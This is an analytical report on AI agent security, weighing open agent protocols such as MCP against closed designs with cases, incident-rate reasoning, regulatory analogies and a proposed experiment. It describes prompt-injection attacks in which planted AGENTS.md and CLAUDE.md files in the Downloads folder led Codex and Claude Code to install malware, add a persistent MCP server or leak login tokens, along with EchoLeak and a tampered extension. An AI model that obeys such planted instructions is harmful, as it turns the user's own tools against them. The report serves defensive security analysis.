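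Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that any other extension in the same browser could make it read the user's email, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked, but it did not check whether the click was real. This was an ordinary programming mistake, and another extension could exploit it without using an agent protocol. The security company Manifold rated the flaw as critical if the user had turned on a mode that lets Claude act without asking.

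Programming tools had similar problems. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reports that one file could read a developer's whole disk through the browsers in VS Code and Codex. Neither had a fix as of 29 October.

Attackers have used a trusted name to distribute malware through a store that a single company controlled. For about 11 hours, the code editor Cursor's own marketplace offered a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Copies from Anthropic's official channels were safe. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the malware gathered information about the machine and tried to open a connection for remote access.

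MCP's role is harder to judge in a case that Forever Security published on 22 October. Coding agents read instruction files in the folder where they start, and developers use these files to explain how a project works. *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the company found a malicious instruction file, AGENTS.md, in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like engineering notes but told the agent to install a known malicious package. Forever's software blocked the installation.

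Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers showed that a web page can save such a file without a click, but David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that this doesn't prove an attacker used this method. Chrome, Edge and Firefox also show a notification when they save the file, and Brave asks first.

Codex was already following the attacker's instructions from the planted file before MCP was involved. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* explains that the instructions were to add an MCP server to Codex's general settings, so that the attacker's command would run in every later session. Any other setting that starts a program would presumably have served the same purpose.

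The researchers also wrote a file that redirected Claude Code's traffic to their server and exposed the user's login token. This version did not use MCP. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports success in over 90% of tests on Codex, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware, and in about 50% on Claude Code. The two attacks required different actions from the agents, so the figures don't give a fair comparison of the products.

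AGENTS.md is an open format, and OpenAI donated it to the same foundation that hosts MCP. A shared format can let one malicious file work on several agents. But the Claude Code test used CLAUDE.md, Anthropic's own format, so the attack does not depend on a shared format.

Forever Security says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. That is true of the current design, but the companies could change it. Windows and macOS usually mark files that came from the web, and an agent could ask the user before following instructions in a marked file. This would mean more questions for users who download projects legitimately.

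### Why incident counts don't give a rate

| Case | Way in | Open agent protocol | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, 2023 | Web page | Absent | Demonstration |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Absent | Demonstration |
| Claude for Chrome, 2026 | Another browser extension | Not the way in | Demonstration |
| Cursor's marketplace, 2026 | Tampered extension | Not the way in | Real attack |
| Planted file for Codex, 2026 | File in Downloads | Later step | Real file, blocked |
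| Planted file for Claude Code, 2026 | File in Downloads | Absent | Demonstration |

These cases show that an agent can be exposed without an open protocol. They can't show which design is safer, because a selection of closed or partly closed products will contain few attacks through open protocols. MCP has had real incidents too, including the counterfeit Postmark package and the breach at Mittwald.

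Even with a complete list of incidents, comparing the safety of open and closed systems would require figures on how much each is used. Suppose an open system has four published incidents in 2 million sessions and a closed one has ten in 50 million. The closed system has more published incidents but a tenth of the rate, 0.2 per million sessions against 2. Suppose also that researchers find half of the incidents in the open system, whose code they can read, but only one in twenty in the closed one. The true totals would then be 8 and 200, and both systems would have 4 incidents per million sessions.

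Definitions of an incident also vary. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in ChatGPT Plugins Exposed User Data and Accounts* (2024) classes the Salt Labs findings as an incident, although nobody had confirmed any exploitation. Another list might count only thefts and leave them out.

The available usage figures don't resolve this. Forever says about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but its customers are companies, and a company where one employee does this counts the same as one where everyone does. Forever also recorded more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions in that folder, but gives no total number of sessions for comparison.

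### Vehicle data in Massachusetts

Governments have had to decide without such rates how much access to require. In November 2020, about 75% of Massachusetts voters approved a law covering cars that send data wirelessly to their manufacturers. From the 2022 model year, such cars sold in the state had to have a standardised, open platform. Owners and the garages they chose could use it to read repair data and send commands needed for repairs. Manufacturers could not require their own authorisation, and any authorisation system had to be the same for all makes and run by an independent body.

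Supporters argued that manufacturers could otherwise withhold the data to steer repairs to their own dealers. The manufacturers sued, arguing that they would have to remove protections that federal safety law requires.

In June 2023, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told 22 manufacturers that federal law overrode the state's law. It warned that someone with remote access could interfere with steering, acceleration or brakes, possibly in many cars at once. In August it accepted a narrower reading of the state's law that would let manufacturers comply by giving garages access over a short-range connection such as Bluetooth. A federal judge ruled for the state in February 2025, and the manufacturers appealed.

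The compromise still lets an owner choose any garage, but an attacker has to get close to each car, which raises the effort term in the attack surface measure. It is somewhat less convenient, because a garage can't diagnose a car remotely.

NHTSA's concern was reasonable, but the manufacturers' closed systems were not safe to begin with. The Jeep researchers had already taken control of a car through its manufacturer's own cellular connection. Independent access would give attackers another way in, and the risk it adds depends more on its range, permissions and authentication than on who may repair the car.

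### Apple, Google and the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals effective access, free of charge, to the phone features that the platforms' own products use. A platform may protect the integrity of its system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate.

In March 2025, the European Commission told Apple how to open nine iPhone features to other companies' devices, such as watches and headphones, with deadlines running into 2026. Apple objected that it would have to give other companies sensitive data, including the contents of notifications and a history of Wi-Fi networks. It had earlier warned that granting Meta's many requests for access could expose users' messages and calls. Meta replied that Apple was using privacy as an excuse to avoid competition. The Commission says Apple can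 protect users without reserving useful features for its own products. Apple challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in 2025.

Apple is right that it can't control data once another company's device has received it. The main risk here is that the company the user has chosen will misuse the data, and user consent and narrow permissions can limit that risk. Prompt injection becomes a concern if that company's product passes the notifications to a language model, since anyone who can message the user can put text in them.

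In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI assistants access to the Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses. Such proceedings are meant to end within six months. The Commission wants rivals to have an equal chance to compete on phones. Google replied that Android is already open and that more rules, often prompted by competitors' complaints, would harm privacy, security and innovation.

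Any assistant with Gemini's permissions could do serious damage if a message misled it. Gemini itself reads messages from strangers, so excluding rivals does not remove this risk, but admitting them could increase it because some may resist prompt injection less well. The Commission could require every assistant, including Gemini, to pass the same published security test. This would admit competitors while taking Google's security objection into account, although small companies would find the tests harder to afford.

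### Openness or connection

One argument that the exposure is unavoidable is that an open standard exists to let parties who have never met supply tools, claims and requests, and some of them will be dishonest. The agent has to read what they write to choose between them, but no language model can reliably separate useful guidance from manipulation. A registry can make the system safer by rejecting some of these parties, but this also makes it less open. As TechInformed notes, the MCP specification itself acknowledges that the protocol can open paths to arbitrary data and code.

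This argument is stronger because a standard makes connections easy to add, so users add more of them. On this view, the exposure comes from wide use of the standard, and better wording in the specification won't remove it.

EchoLeak supports the opposing view, that the risk comes from connection and model behaviour. Copilot had no third-party tools, yet an email was enough to make it leak data. Willison attributes the leak to combining private data, malicious text and a way to send data out in one system, and a private connector can provide all three. Ravia similarly warns that any application that relies on a language model and accepts untrusted input might be vulnerable.

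Differences between models also support this view. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attack success rates on Claude Fable 5 and Nova Pro differed by 49 percentage points, more than either difference earlier studies reported between MCP and direct tool calls. Exposure may never reach zero, but it depends heavily on the model and on what the agent is allowed to do.

The reply is convincing for attacks that place instructions in emails, documents and web pages, since a closed assistant reads those too. It does not cover agent cards that list false skills or tool descriptions that change after approval. An agent whose owner writes all its tools faces little risk from either. Accepting tools and agents from strangers is itself a cause of these attacks, although fingerprints and outside tests can reduce the exposure.

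The system attacked in EchoLeak was also not fully closed. Microsoft had connected Copilot to the mailbox, so strangers could reach it by email, as the attacker did. Closing the agent protocols would still leave agents exposed to strangers through email and the web, which few organisations could do without.

### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could connect the same agent to the same tools, once through MCP and once through private connectors. The model, permissions, tool descriptions and confirmation screens would have to be identical. The two earlier comparisons of MCP with direct calls came close to this design, but they used different mixtures of attacks.

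A better design would vary two things separately:

| | Only the owner's tools | Tools from strangers as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Private connectors** | A | B |
| **MCP** | C | D |

Each version would receive the same injected emails and web pages. In B and D, some of the strangers' tools would also have poisoned descriptions. If connection and model behaviour cause the problem, the injected emails should succeed about equally often in all four versions. If MCP's format adds to it, C should do worse than A, and D worse than B. If openness adds to it, B should do worse than A, and D worse than C.

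The study would need about 1,090 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 20% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 per version. Repeating one attack would not provide independent trials, because every result would depend on the same wording. The attackers should also be able to adapt to each version, and the researchers should record how many ordinary tasks each version completes.

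Such a test would still miss the effect of making connections easier to add, because it fixes the number of tools in advance. A company could measure that effect by randomly assigning teams to use either MCP or private connectors, then letting each team add whatever tools it wanted within the company's rules. With the employees' consent, it could send the agents harmless test injections and record how many messages each agent read, how many tools it had and how often it followed an injection. Teams with MCP would probably add more tools. The controlled test would measure how much MCP changes the risk of a given set of connections, and the company trial would also include the effect of having more connections.
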